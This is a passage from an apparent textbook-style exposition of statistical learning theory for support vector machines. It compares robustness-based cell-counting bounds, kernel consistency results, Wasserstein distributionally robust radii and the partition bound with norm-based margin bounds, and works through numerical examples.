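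One can do better still by bounding the average of $\gamma$, which is at most $\sqrt{T_c/(2m)}$ for every distribution, and then using McDiarmid's inequality to limit how far $\gamma$ rises above its average. That brings the requirement to about 28,000, and the same number is enough for the true risk. Xu and colleagues instead pass to the true risk with an argument like Markov's inequality. Done carefully, that argument shows that the average of $\gamma$ over test samples exceeds $2\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$ times the tail bound. (The paper prints $\lambda$ in place of $2\lambda$, which makes no difference in the limit.)

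No refinement of this kind removes the number of cells. The required sample remains proportional to $T_c$ when $T_c$ is large.

The cell argument also misses pairs of nearby pictures on opposite sides of a cell border. The next section avoids this by measuring the distances between two samples directly.

Xu and colleagues remark that almost all examples have partners as the sample grows, even if the input space is unbounded. One can apply the lemma inside a bounded region that holds all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability. But the size of that region depends on the unknown distribution, so this argument doesn't give a sample size.

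### Where the complexity went

In the tail bound, $T_c$ plays the role that the VC dimension plays in the uniform bound. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{8\,\big((T_c+1)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{m}},$$

which has the same form as $C\sqrt{(d+\ln(1/\delta))/m}$, with 450 where the uniform bound for lines has 3.

The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality explains the resemblance. The sum of the differences $|N_t/m-p_t|$ is twice the largest gap, over all unions of cells, between the share of the sample in the union and the union's probability. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of the $2^{T_c}$ unions. Xu and Mannor give the argument in this form when they extend it to samples from a Markov chain, where each example depends on the one before.

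Each union corresponds to a classifier that outputs +1 inside the union and −1 outside. The class of these classifiers can label one point per cell in every possible way but cannot give two points in the same cell different labels, so its VC dimension is exactly $T_c$. The proof therefore uses uniform convergence for a class of VC dimension 450 to obtain a bound for lines.

The result is itself a uniform convergence theorem. The share $\gamma$ depends on the two samples and on $c$, but not on $w$ or $b$, so when $\gamma$ is small the bound holds for all linear classifiers at once. For classifiers with $\|w\|\le B$, the true risk exceeds the training hinge loss by at most $\gamma+cB$.

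For a given displacement, the perturbation bound depends neither on the richness of the class nor on i.i.d. sampling. But in this theorem, Xu and colleagues use i.i.d. sampling to limit the displacement, which adds a complexity term that measures the input space instead of the set of classifiers. According to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), Xu and Mannor later called this kind of dependence a disadvantage of their method and asked for a way to improve it. The 2022 paper gives tighter bounds in response.

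The distance term also adds to the bound. With $c=0.1$ and $\|w\|=5$, $c\|w\|$ is 0.5, so with the 252,000 pictures we can guarantee only that the true risk is at most 0.6 plus the training hinge loss. Reducing $c$ to 0.01 lowers $c\|w\|$ to 0.05 but raises the number of cells to about 40,000 and the required sample to 22 million. With 250,000 pictures and the best choice of $c$, about 0.043, $\gamma$ and $c\|w\|$ sum to 0.43. The sharper count of unpaired pictures reduces this to 0.31, and the bound on the average of $\gamma$ together with McDiarmid's inequality reduces it to 0.24.

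For the same pictures and all weight vectors of norm at most 5, the norm-based bound for the SVM, which structural risk minimization (SRM) uses to set the regularization strength, adds only 0.034. Quadrupling the number of examples halves its complexity term, whatever the number of features. Halving $\gamma+c\|w\|$ in the pairing theorem takes $2^{n+2}$ times as many examples with $n$ features, which is 16 times as many with two features and 4,096 times with ten.

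Bounds of this kind existed before 2008. In 1999 Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved margin bounds that do not depend on the number of features. In 2002 Bartlett and Mendelson removed a logarithmic factor from the version that allows some training points inside the margin. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) gives a bound that depends on the margin, the share of training points inside it, the failure probability and the sample size. Up to a constant factor, this bound matches a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020, so no bound in these quantities that holds for all distributions can be much smaller. For linear SVMs, the norm is therefore a better measure of complexity than the cell count.

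### Kernels, and an infinite VC dimension

The pairing argument is more useful for SVMs with curved boundaries. Replacing each picture with five quadratic features turned ellipses in the seabass square into hyperplanes. A kernel does this without computing the features. It is a function $k(x,x')$ equal to the inner product $\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$ of two feature vectors. For example, $(1+\langle x,x'\rangle)^2$ is the inner product for the five quadratic features and a constant feature, after some of the features are rescaled.

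The best weight vector for an SVM is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors of the training examples, so the score becomes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+b.$$

Training and prediction then need only values of $k$, and the number of features can be infinite. The Gaussian kernel is the standard example:

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$.

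Burges shows in a tutorial on SVMs that Gaussian-kernel SVMs have infinite VC dimension. If any number of points are all at least $10\sigma$ apart, the kernel between any two is below $10^{-21}$, so their feature vectors are almost exactly perpendicular. With weights $\alpha_i=y_i$ and $b=0$, the score at each point is then almost exactly its label, whatever the labels are. The class therefore shatters sets of every size.

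In a bounded space such as the unit square, this construction needs a small width $\sigma$, and Burges suggests restricting $\sigma$ to control the VC dimension there. Restricting $\sigma$ doesn't work if the weights are unrestricted. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, notes that the VC dimension is infinite for every universal kernel on an infinite input space. A kernel is universal if its scores can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and the Gaussian kernel is universal for every fixed width.

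The VC bound is therefore vacuous for Gaussian kernels at every sample size, although SVMs with these kernels often predict very well. Burges calls this a "striking conundrum".

### From feature space to input space

The perturbation bound carries over to kernels with the feature vectors in place of the inputs. Gaussian kernels always separate the training data, so the exact equivalence with worst-case training fails, but the inequality used to prove the bound still holds. The displacements now occur in feature space, where they have little physical meaning. For example, it is unclear how far measurement noise moves an image in an infinite-dimensional feature space.

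Xu and colleagues connect the two spaces through the identity

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2=k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x').$$

They call a kernel smooth, roughly, if the right-hand side goes to zero as the inputs approach each other, at a rate that holds everywhere in the input space. Every continuous kernel on a closed and bounded space is smooth in this sense. For the Gaussian kernel, the right-hand side is at most $\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma^2$, so moving a picture a distance $r$ moves its feature vector by at most $r/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, moving a picture by 0.01 changes its score by at most $0.1\,\|w\|$.

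An infinite-dimensional feature space may require infinitely many cells, in which case the counting lemma in the pairing argument fails. Xu and colleagues therefore put the cells in the input space and make them small enough that any two inputs in one cell have feature vectors at most $c$ apart. The rest of the proof and the tail bound stay the same.

For a Gaussian kernel on the seabass square with $c=0.1$, a width of 1 requires 450 cells, as in the linear case. A width of 0.1 requires cells in which inputs are at most 0.01 apart, which means 40,000 cells and 22 million examples. Narrower kernels allow more intricate boundaries, but they need more cells and therefore more examples. These sample sizes are impractical but finite, whereas the VC bound gives no guarantee.

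An appendix to the paper claims a stronger connection for kernels that depend only on distance. According to this theorem, the highest score that a displacement of at most $c$ in the input space can produce equals the highest score from a displacement of a corresponding length in feature space. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem of this description.

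The proof in the appendix wrongly assumes that inputs can be found whose feature vectors approach any given point near $\Phi(x)$ in feature space. Most of these points are weighted sums of feature vectors and do not lie close to the feature vector of any single input. For example, take a Gaussian kernel with $w=\Phi(x)$ and $b=0$. The score is already at its maximum of 1 at $x$, so moving the input can only lower it, but moving the feature vector in the direction of $w$ raises the score above 1. The pairing theorem for kernels doesn't use the appendix, so the error doesn't affect it.

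### The consistency theorem

The Bayes risk is the lowest true risk that any classifier can reach on a given distribution. A learning method is consistent if its true risk converges to the Bayes risk as the sample grows. In the SVM objective, the regularization strength $c$ weighs the norm against the mean hinge loss, and it is also the pairing distance. Xu and colleagues prove that an SVM with a smooth, universal kernel is consistent for every distribution on a bounded input space if $c$ goes to zero slowly enough, with the convergence holding with probability 1.

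Steinwart had already proved this kind of result for a wide range of loss functions. His proof has four steps:

1. For each $c$, some classifier minimizes the expected hinge loss plus $c$ times the norm.
2. As $c$ goes to zero, this minimum approaches the lowest possible expected hinge loss, provided the kernel is universal.
3. A classifier whose expected hinge loss is close to the lowest possible value has a true risk close to the Bayes risk.
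4. The hinge loss of the trained SVM on the sample is close to its expected hinge loss.

Xu and colleagues keep steps 1 to 3 and use the pairing theorem to prove step 4. The trained SVM's objective value is at most 1, the value for the zero classifier, so its norm is at most $1/c$. The hinge loss of an unpaired test example is therefore at most $3+2K/c$, where $K$ is the largest value of $k(x,x)$. The expected hinge loss of the SVM is at most $\gamma(3+2K/c)$ plus the value of its training objective. That value is no larger than the one for the fixed classifier in step 1, to which the ordinary law of large numbers applies. If $c$ shrinks slowly enough that $\gamma/c$ still goes to zero, the bound approaches the lowest possible hinge loss.

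The requirement that $c$ shrink slowly can be severe. Xu and colleagues give a schedule in which $T_c$ stays below about $m^{1/8}/\ln 2$. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the seabass square, $c$ would reach 0.1 only after about $10^{20}$ examples. Faster schedules also work in the square, but with more features, $c$ must shrink more slowly. Some of Steinwart's conditions, by contrast, are the same for every universal kernel and every number of features.

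Steinwart used stability and covering numbers in the step that Xu and colleagues replaced. Covering numbers count the functions needed to approximate every score of bounded norm. Xu and colleagues describe the step as relying on VC dimension and stability, but VC dimension would not have helped because it is infinite for universal kernels. Their new proof counts cells in the input space instead of functions. Steinwart had described his approach as modular and noted that any new inequality for step 4 could be used.

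Unlike the stability argument, the pairing proof directly covers SVMs with the constant $b$. Adding $b$ can make an SVM too sensitive to single examples for the stability argument to apply, and Steinwart needed covering numbers for that case.

The proof shows that robustness to small displacements is sufficient for step 4, but Steinwart had already shown that stability and limited covering numbers are sufficient too. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in describing the result as establishing "robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well", since robustness is only one of several ways to prove the theorem.

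Smoothness is not enough for consistency either, because step 2 can fail without a universal kernel. Polynomial kernels are smooth, yet *On the Influence of the Kernel* proves that SVMs using them can behave arbitrarily badly even on simple problems without noise. The pairing theorem still holds for these kernels, but it ensures only that a low training hinge loss carries over to new data, not that any boundary of the permitted degree achieves a low loss.

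### A kernel that memorizes

To show that smoothness matters, Xu and colleagues construct a kernel without it:

$$k(x,x')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=x',\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every input gets a feature vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. Any two distinct inputs are therefore $\sqrt2$ apart in feature space, so two seabass pictures that differ by 0.001 in brightness are as far apart as two pictures at opposite corners of the square.

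An SVM with this kernel can fit any training labels if no input occurs twice with different labels. But on a new input, all the kernel values are zero and the score is $b$, so the classifier gives the same answer for every picture it has not seen. If half of all pictures show seabass, it errs on half of the new ones, whatever the sample size and regularization strength. Like a classifier that stores its training examples, it only memorizes. The norm penalty protects it against small displacements in feature space, but any change in an input, however small, moves the feature vector by $\sqrt2$.

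The pairing bound is correctly vacuous for this kernel when $c$ is below $\sqrt2$, because only identical inputs can form pairs and so $\gamma$ is 1.

The VC dimension doesn't distinguish the memorizing kernel from the Gaussian one, since it is infinite for both. At first sight norm-based capacity bounds don't either. The complexity term that Bartlett and Mendelson derive for kernel classifiers of norm at most $B$ is proportional to

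$$\frac{B}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^m k(x_i,x_i)}.$$

It uses only the values $k(x_i,x_i)$, which are 1 for both kernels, so the term is proportional to $B/\sqrt m$ in both cases. (Bartlett and Mendelson require kernels to be continuous, which formally excludes the memorizing kernel, but the calculation of this term doesn't use continuity.)

The difference lies in the norm needed to fit the data. With the memorizing kernel, each training example needs its own share of the weight vector. Suppose there are $m$ distinct inputs, half with each label. A weight vector of norm $B$ can raise the average of $y_if(x_i)$ to at most $B/\sqrt m$, so the mean hinge loss is at least $1-B/\sqrt m$. The norm-based bound that sets the regularization strength in SRM adds $2B/\sqrt m$ to this, because the feature vectors have length 1. The sum is at least

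$$1-\frac{B}{\sqrt m}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}=1+\frac{B}{\sqrt m}.$$

The bound is therefore vacuous for every $B$ and every sample size, as it should be for a classifier that only memorizes.

With a Gaussian kernel, nearby examples share the same part of the weight vector. If a score of norm 10 separates the seabass from everything else with little hinge loss, it will also do so on a larger sample. Its complexity term is 0.2 with 10,000 examples and 0.02 with a million. If the labels are coin tosses, the calculation for the memorizing kernel also applies on average to the Gaussian kernel, and the bound is again vacuous.

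So the counterexample is evidence against using the VC dimension to measure the complexity of kernel methods, but not against complexity-based bounds in general. The norm-based bound uses the fit to the labels to detect memorization, while the pairing bound uses only the kernel and the inputs.

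## Choosing the size of the perturbation with Wasserstein distance

Counting cells ignores how close two pictures are when they lie on opposite sides of a border. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two samples are without using cells. For two samples of equal size, it is the smallest average distance between paired points over all one-to-one pairings of the samples. For example, the samples {0.1, 0.5, 0.9} and {0.2, 0.4, 0.9} are (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.067 apart. For distributions in general, it is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other.

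Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses this distance to set up a cautious learner. Let $\hat P$ be the distribution that puts probability $1/m$ on each of the $m$ training examples. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within distance $r$ of $\hat P$:

$$\min_w\ \max_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P)\le r}\ E_Q\big[\max(0,\ 1-y\langle w,x\rangle)\big].$$

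The distributions within distance $r$ of the sample form a ball of radius $r$. With 200 pictures and $r=0.02$, the ball contains the distributions that result from moving every picture by 0.02 or moving four pictures by 1. It also contains distributions that spread the mass of each picture over a continuous region, so it may contain the distribution that produced the pictures. If the features vary continuously, a set of displaced copies of the sample cannot contain that distribution.

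### From the worst case to the norm penalty

The distance between two examples must also account for their labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, add a fixed cost $\kappa$ to the distance between the inputs whenever the labels differ. If $\kappa$ is infinite, labels cannot change, and the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\big)+r\,\|w\|.$$

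This is the support vector machine (SVM) objective divided by $m$, so the radius is the displacement budget per example, $r=c/m$.

The loss cannot be higher than this, for the same reason as with a shared displacement budget. To show that this bound is tight, we can move a small share $\gamma$ of one example's mass a distance $rm/\gamma$ in the direction that lowers its score fastest, which keeps the average distance at $r$. If the example had a score $s\ge1$ on the correct side, the average loss rises by $r\|w\|-(s-1)\gamma/m$, which approaches $r\|w\|$ as $\gamma$ shrinks.

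The equivalence of Xu and colleagues requires that no line separates the data, and splitting the mass removes this condition. For the four separable points −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, with the score $4x$ and a total budget of 0.6, moving whole points raises the total loss to at most 1.4, although the penalty is 2.4. If instead 1% of the mass at −0.5 moves 60 units to the right, its loss is 239, which adds 2.39 to the total. Because the data may now be separable, the formula also holds for SVMs with Gaussian kernels, which always separate their training data, if the mass moves in feature space.

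The formula requires that inputs can move anywhere in the space and that the norm of $w$ is dual to the norm used to measure distance. If the pictures must stay inside the unit square, the worst case may be smaller, so the formula is only an upper bound. For other convex losses with a bounded slope, the penalty is multiplied by the loss's steepest slope.

### Allowing labels to change

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object to an infinite $\kappa$ because it treats the recorded labels as exact. They tested finite values on pairs of similar handwritten digits, training on 500 images and testing on about 12,000. They measured distance by the largest change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of $\kappa=0.25$ gave the best accuracy at every radius, so changing a label added as much to the distance as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range.

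In a second experiment they chose the radius, $\kappa$ and the kernel settings by cross-validation. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy on 3 versus 8 rose from 95.2% for the ordinary SVM to 97.0%. With a Gaussian kernel the gains were only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The results on ten smaller public datasets are less uniform than the consistent improvement they report. The ordinary SVM scored higher on the climate and ionosphere data for two of the three norms, and most differences were smaller than the variation between trials.

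These experiments support the idea of allowing for wrong labels. They don't test any formula for the radius, because cross-validation chose it.

### A radius that covers the true distribution

If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is at least the expected loss on new examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues turn this into a generalization bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every weight vector $w$ has an expected loss no higher than its worst-case loss over the ball, provided that the radius is

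$$r=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,m}\right)^{1/d}$$

or larger, where $d>2$ is the dimension of the data. The formula applies once $m$ is at least $\ln(c_1/\delta)/c_2$. It rests on a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin from 2015, which assumes an i.i.d. sample and light tails, meaning that very large inputs are extremely rare. Bounded features always meet this condition.

The bound has no term for the hypothesis class and holds even if the VC dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues had replaced complexity with robustness in the same way, but they assumed a bounded input space and aimed to prove consistency.

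In the ball for the ordinary SVM, labels cannot change, so every distribution has the same share of seabass as the sample, and the ball almost never contains the true distribution. Counting a label change as a finite distance $\kappa$ solves this without changing the classifier. If no input is longer than $R$ and the score has no constant $b$, changing a label raises the hinge loss by at most $2R\|w\|$. With $\kappa=2R$, moving the input the same distance can raise the loss by at least as much, so the worst case is still the mean loss plus $r\|w\|$.

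The radius shrinks slowly because a finite sample leaves gaps in a high-dimensional space, and halving it takes about $2^d$ times as many examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no theorem can improve this rate for distributions in general. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the distribution's tails and the dimension, and the paper gives no values for them, so a user can't compute the radius from the formula.

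### Comparing the two weights on the norm

The norm-based bound behind structural risk minimization (SRM) also puts a weight of order $R/\sqrt m$ on $\|w\|$. The two weights can be compared directly if the unknown constants are left out. This comparison is an original calculation, not a result from these papers.

With $R=1$, $m=10{,}000$ and the usual factor of 2, SRM's weight is $2/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02$. In ten dimensions, the covering radius is about $10{,}000^{-1/10}=0.4$, which is 20 times as large. Reducing the radius to 0.02 would take about $10^{17}$ examples.

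The constants don't explain the difference. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions. The points within distance $t$ of at least one of the $m$ training examples fill at most a fraction $mt^{10}$ of the ball. With $m=10{,}000$, the average distance from a new input to the nearest training example is therefore at least $\frac{10}{11}m^{-1/10}\approx 0.36$, and the covering radius is at least as large.

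If the inputs are spread evenly over the ball, the SVM's best weight vector with this penalty weight is zero whatever the labels are. Raising the norm by one unit lowers the mean hinge loss by at most about 0.24, the average size of an input's component along any one direction, but adds at least 0.36 to the penalty. SRM's penalty weight of 0.02, by contrast, gives a norm of about 8 and a mean hinge loss of about 0.16 when the sign of the first feature determines the label.

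In this comparison, the perturbation approach regularizes far more heavily than SRM, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues suggested. But the result depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, both weights shrink at nearly the same rate, and the constants determine which is larger. The covering radius can also be much smaller than $m^{-1/d}$ if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space.

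### The class behind the covering radius

A theorem of Leonid Kantorovich explains why the covering radius is so large. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions whose slope is at most 1. A ball that covers the true distribution therefore gives uniform convergence for all such functions, including ones that wiggle between the training points in ways no linear classifier can. The hypothesis class doesn't appear in the bound because the bound covers this much richer class instead, and counting cells had a similar effect.

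For a linear SVM, the worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball only has to exceed the true loss for linear scores, and a ball can do this without containing the true distribution. The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that containing the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and that the smallest valid radius often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain it.

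Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues measured this on an artificial problem with 20 features and between 10 and 1,000 training examples. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with 100,000 test examples and compared three radii:

- the one that cross-validation chose,
- the one with the lowest test error,
- the smallest one for which the worst-case loss exceeded the test loss in at least 95% of trials.

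All three shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt m$, which falls by a factor of 10 over this range, while $m^{-1/20}$ falls by only about 20%. So on this problem, the radius needed for the guarantee shrank at roughly the same rate as SRM's weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) sets up the same three-way comparison for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of a numerical outcome.

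### Radii that shrink like $m^{-1/2}$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also prove a bound with a radius of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor, but they require the norm of $w$ to stay above a minimum and limit how much any two allowed weight vectors can differ in each feature. They admit that the minimum norm is restrictive for classification. The radius grows with the number of features and with the ratio of the largest allowed difference to the minimum norm.

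In ten dimensions with 10,000 examples, the first term of their formula alone is at least 0.4 if the allowed weight vectors include a single-feature vector of minimum norm and its negative. The formula improves on the covering radius only with larger samples.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) reports that Jose Blanchet and colleagues had already found a radius of order $1/\sqrt m$. They required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best classifier as the true distribution, rather than the true distribution itself. Their result holds only in the limit of large samples with the dimension fixed.

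Gao's own result applies to finite samples and general losses. He starts from a single function $f$ with slope at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$E[f]\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f(z_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{m}}\ \mathrm{Lip}(f),$$

where $z_i$ is a training example and $\tau$ describes how concentrated the distribution is. For bounded data, Gao takes $\tau$ to be twice the squared diameter of the data space. The bound needs no covering and contains no dimension, but like Hoeffding's inequality it doesn't apply to a function chosen from the data.

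For a finite list of functions, Gao splits the failure probability among them. For an infinite set, he writes that "some notion of complexity of the function class" is needed. His radius therefore includes a complexity term, which the covering radius did not.

He offers two versions. The first uses the covering number, the smallest number of weight vectors needed for every allowed weight vector to be within $1/m$ of one of them. Its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of features $d$, so the radius is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ up to a logarithmic factor. The second uses a localized Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions of limited slope can match random signs. It adds a term $\sqrt{4s+2/m}$ to the radius, where $s$ is the value at which the complexity of the functions with squared slope at most $s$ equals $s$.

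For linear scores, the random-walk argument from SRM bounds the complexity by $R\sqrt{s/m}$, which equals $s$ when $s=R^2/m$. The added term is then at least $2R/\sqrt m$, which is the weight that SRM puts on the norm. Gao's version for the hinge loss doubles this value.

The weights in the table are calculated from the published formulas for ten features, $R=1$, norms up to 5 and 95% confidence. The papers do not report these numbers. The SRM row leaves out a confidence term that barely depends on $w$, while Gao's formulas include their confidence terms in the weight.

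| Source of the weight on ‖w‖ | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SRM, $2R/\sqrt m$ | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Gao, localized complexity | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Gao, covering number | 0.32 | 0.037 |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, restricted weights, first term only | at least 0.40 | at least 0.04 |
| Ball that covers the true distribution, inputs spread evenly | at least 0.36 | at least 0.23 |

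Part of the difference between SRM and Gao comes from loose constants. For bounded data, $\tau$ can be sharpened to a quarter of Gao's value, which would halve the covering-number weight. The localized weight does not depend on the number of features, but the covering-number weight rises to about 1 with 100 features and 10,000 examples.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still presents the covering radius, with the light-tail condition, as the classical construction. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports that most existing bounds require the radius to go to zero as the sample grows. It also describes dimension-independent bounds from 2023 that allow a fixed radius and protect against a change in the distribution.

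### A bound that depends only on the best classifier

Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, question whether earlier robustness bounds avoid depending on the hypothesis class at all. Bounds based on stability, robustness or a norm depend on the classifier that the algorithm returns, which varies with the random sample and could be any of many members of the class. Turning such a bound into a guarantee requires averaging over the possible outputs or taking the worst one, and either step makes the guarantee depend on the rest of the class again.

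For example, the SVM's perturbation bound contains $r\|w\|$. Before training, the only general limit on $\|w\|$ is $1/r$, because the zero weight vector achieves an objective of 1. The penalty could therefore be as large as 1.

The criticism is weaker once training is over. The perturbation bound holds for every $w$ at once, so we can compute it from the norm of the trained classifier. But we can't use it to predict before training how good that classifier will be. Zeng and Lam address this question by bounding the excess risk, the difference between the expected loss of the chosen classifier and that of the best one in the class.

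Let $H(w)$ be the expected hinge loss and $\hat H(w)$ the mean training loss. Let $\hat w$ be the solution of the robust problem and $w^*$ the best weight vector in the class. If the ball contains the true distribution and the worst-case loss is $\hat H(w)+r\|w\|$, then

$$H(\hat w)\ \le\ \hat H(\hat w)+r\|\hat w\|\ \le\ \hat H(w^*)+r\|w^*\|\ \le\ H(w^*)+2r\|w^*\|.$$

The first step holds because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the true loss, and the second because $\hat w$ minimizes the worst-case loss. The last step compares the training and true losses of $w^*$, not $\hat w$, so the class affects the bound only by determining which classifier is best. When an algorithm simply minimizes training error, the first step fails and a uniform bound over the class must replace it.

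The Wasserstein version assumes an i.i.d. sample with light tails, a loss with bounded slope for the best classifier, and a radius large enough to cover the true distribution. Its rate, $m^{-1/d}$, is slow. With $r=0.4$ and $\|w^*\|=5$, it bounds the excess risk by 4, which is uninformative because comparing $\hat w$ with the zero vector already gives a bound of 1. Zeng and Lam recommend this version only when the complexity of the class matters more than the rate.

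The three steps also closely resemble the argument behind the reliability guarantee for SRM, where the penalty of the selected classifier cancels as well. For the norm-penalized SVM with SRM's weight of $2R/\sqrt m$, twice the penalty on $w^*$ is $4R\|w^*\|/\sqrt m$, or 0.2 in the same example, and chance adds roughly 0.1. That bound compares the error rate of the selected classifier with the expected hinge loss of $w^*$. It also depends on the class mainly through the norm of one good classifier, so this dependence is less distinctive of DRO than Zeng and Lam suggest.

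Their main result replaces the Wasserstein distance with the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the largest difference between the averages of any function in a kernel's function space with norm at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most

$$\frac{2KM}{\sqrt m}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big),$$

where $K^2$ bounds $k(z,z)$ and $M$ bounds the norm of the best classifier's loss in that function space. With 10,000 examples, $K=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $0.069M$ in any dimension.

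The requirement that the loss lie in the function space is restrictive. For a Gaussian kernel, the space contains no nonzero polynomial, and it excludes the hinge loss because every function in the space is smooth and the hinge loss has a corner. Zeng and Lam extend the result to losses outside the space, but the bound then shrinks only as an inverse power of the logarithm of the sample size.

They also concede that the bound still relies on uniform convergence, "hidden in the distance construction". For the maximum mean discrepancy, this means uniform convergence over a ball in the kernel's space. If the hypothesis class is much smaller than that ball, minimizing the training error has the better guarantee. Enlarging the class can also change which classifier is best, so some dependence on the class always remains.

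Zeng and Lam test the method on a problem that suits it especially well. The loss is $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2+\langle z,\theta-v\rangle$, where $v$ is known and $z$ is five-dimensional random noise with mean zero. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero for every $z$, so the robust learner selects that point once the radius is large enough. With 200 examples and the widest noise, its excess risk was below $10^{-20}$, compared with about 10 for minimizing the training loss. Zeng and Lam picked the best radius from a grid and present the result as a check on the theory, not as advice on choosing the radius. The problem isn't a classification problem, and few problems have a solution whose loss doesn't depend on the data.

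The approach has a clearer advantage when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. The Wasserstein bound on the excess risk is then $2\|w^*\|$ times the sum of the covering radius and the distance between the two distributions. If muddy water moves the seabass pictures by 0.05 on average, the shift adds 0.5 to the bound for $\|w^*\|=5$. The usual analysis of training-error minimization multiplies the shift by the largest norm in the class instead. But the user must choose a radius that includes the shift, and its size cannot be estimated from training data alone.

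## Majority vote over cells: the partition bound

The pairing theorem for support vector machines (SVMs) uses the number of cells in a grid laid over the input space. Xu and Mannor extended this cell-based approach beyond SVMs. Their bound applies to any learning algorithm whose loss varies little within a cell, whether or not the algorithm uses a norm, a kernel or a linear boundary.

The simplest example is majority voting. We divide the seabass square into a 10 × 10 grid and give each small square the majority label of the training pictures in it, with ties going to seabass. Every new picture then gets the label of the small square it falls in.

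### Robustness with respect to fixed cells

An algorithm is $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust if the data space, the set of all picture-label pairs, can be divided into $K$ disjoint cells so that, for every training sample, the trained classifier's losses on a training example and any other example in the same cell differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ may depend on the sample. The definition places no condition on cells that hold no training example.

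For majority voting, we use one cell for each combination of a grid square and a label. Two seabass pictures from the same square get the same prediction, so they have the same loss. With $K$ grid squares there are $2K$ cells, and the loss is constant on each, so the algorithm is $(2K,0)$-robust. A linear classifier may not be $(2K,0)$-robust with the same cells, because a cell that its line cuts can contain both correct and incorrect predictions.

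Xu and Mannor state in the 2010 version of their paper that neither $K$ nor the cells may depend on the training set. Otherwise the bound below could fail, for example for the classifier that stores its training examples and answers +1 everywhere else. If we drew the cells after seeing the data, we could put the training points in one cell and the rest of the data space in another. The loss is 0 throughout the first cell, and the second contains no training example, so the classifier would be $(2,0)$-robust. With 10,000 examples the bound would limit its true risk to 0.03, but its true risk is 1/2. This almost surely cannot happen with cells fixed in advance, because the sample almost surely has no points in a fixed cell of probability zero.

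The cells may depend on data other than the training sample. For example, *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, by Kenji Kawaguchi, Zhun Deng and colleagues, forms cells by grouping inputs around a separate set of unlabelled examples.

### The proof

Let $\mu_i$ be the probability that a new example falls in cell $i$, and let $N_i$ be the number of the $m$ training examples there. Let $a_i$ be the average loss of the trained classifier on new examples from cell $i$. The true risk is $\sum_i\mu_ia_i$. The proof compares it with the training error through the intermediate quantity $\sum_i(N_i/m)\,a_i$, which weights the same average losses by each cell's share of the training examples.

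This intermediate quantity is within $\varepsilon$ of the training error, because each training example in cell $i$ has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of every other loss in the cell, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of their average $a_i$. Empty cells have weight zero, so the loss there doesn't matter yet.

The intermediate quantity differs from the true risk by $\sum_i a_i(\mu_i-N_i/m)$. If the loss is never negative and never above $M$, this is at most $M\sum_i|\mu_i-N_i/m|$ in size. The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, which Xu and colleagues also used for the SVM, bounds the sum. Adding the two differences gives the partition bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

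$$|L-\hat L|\ \le\ \varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

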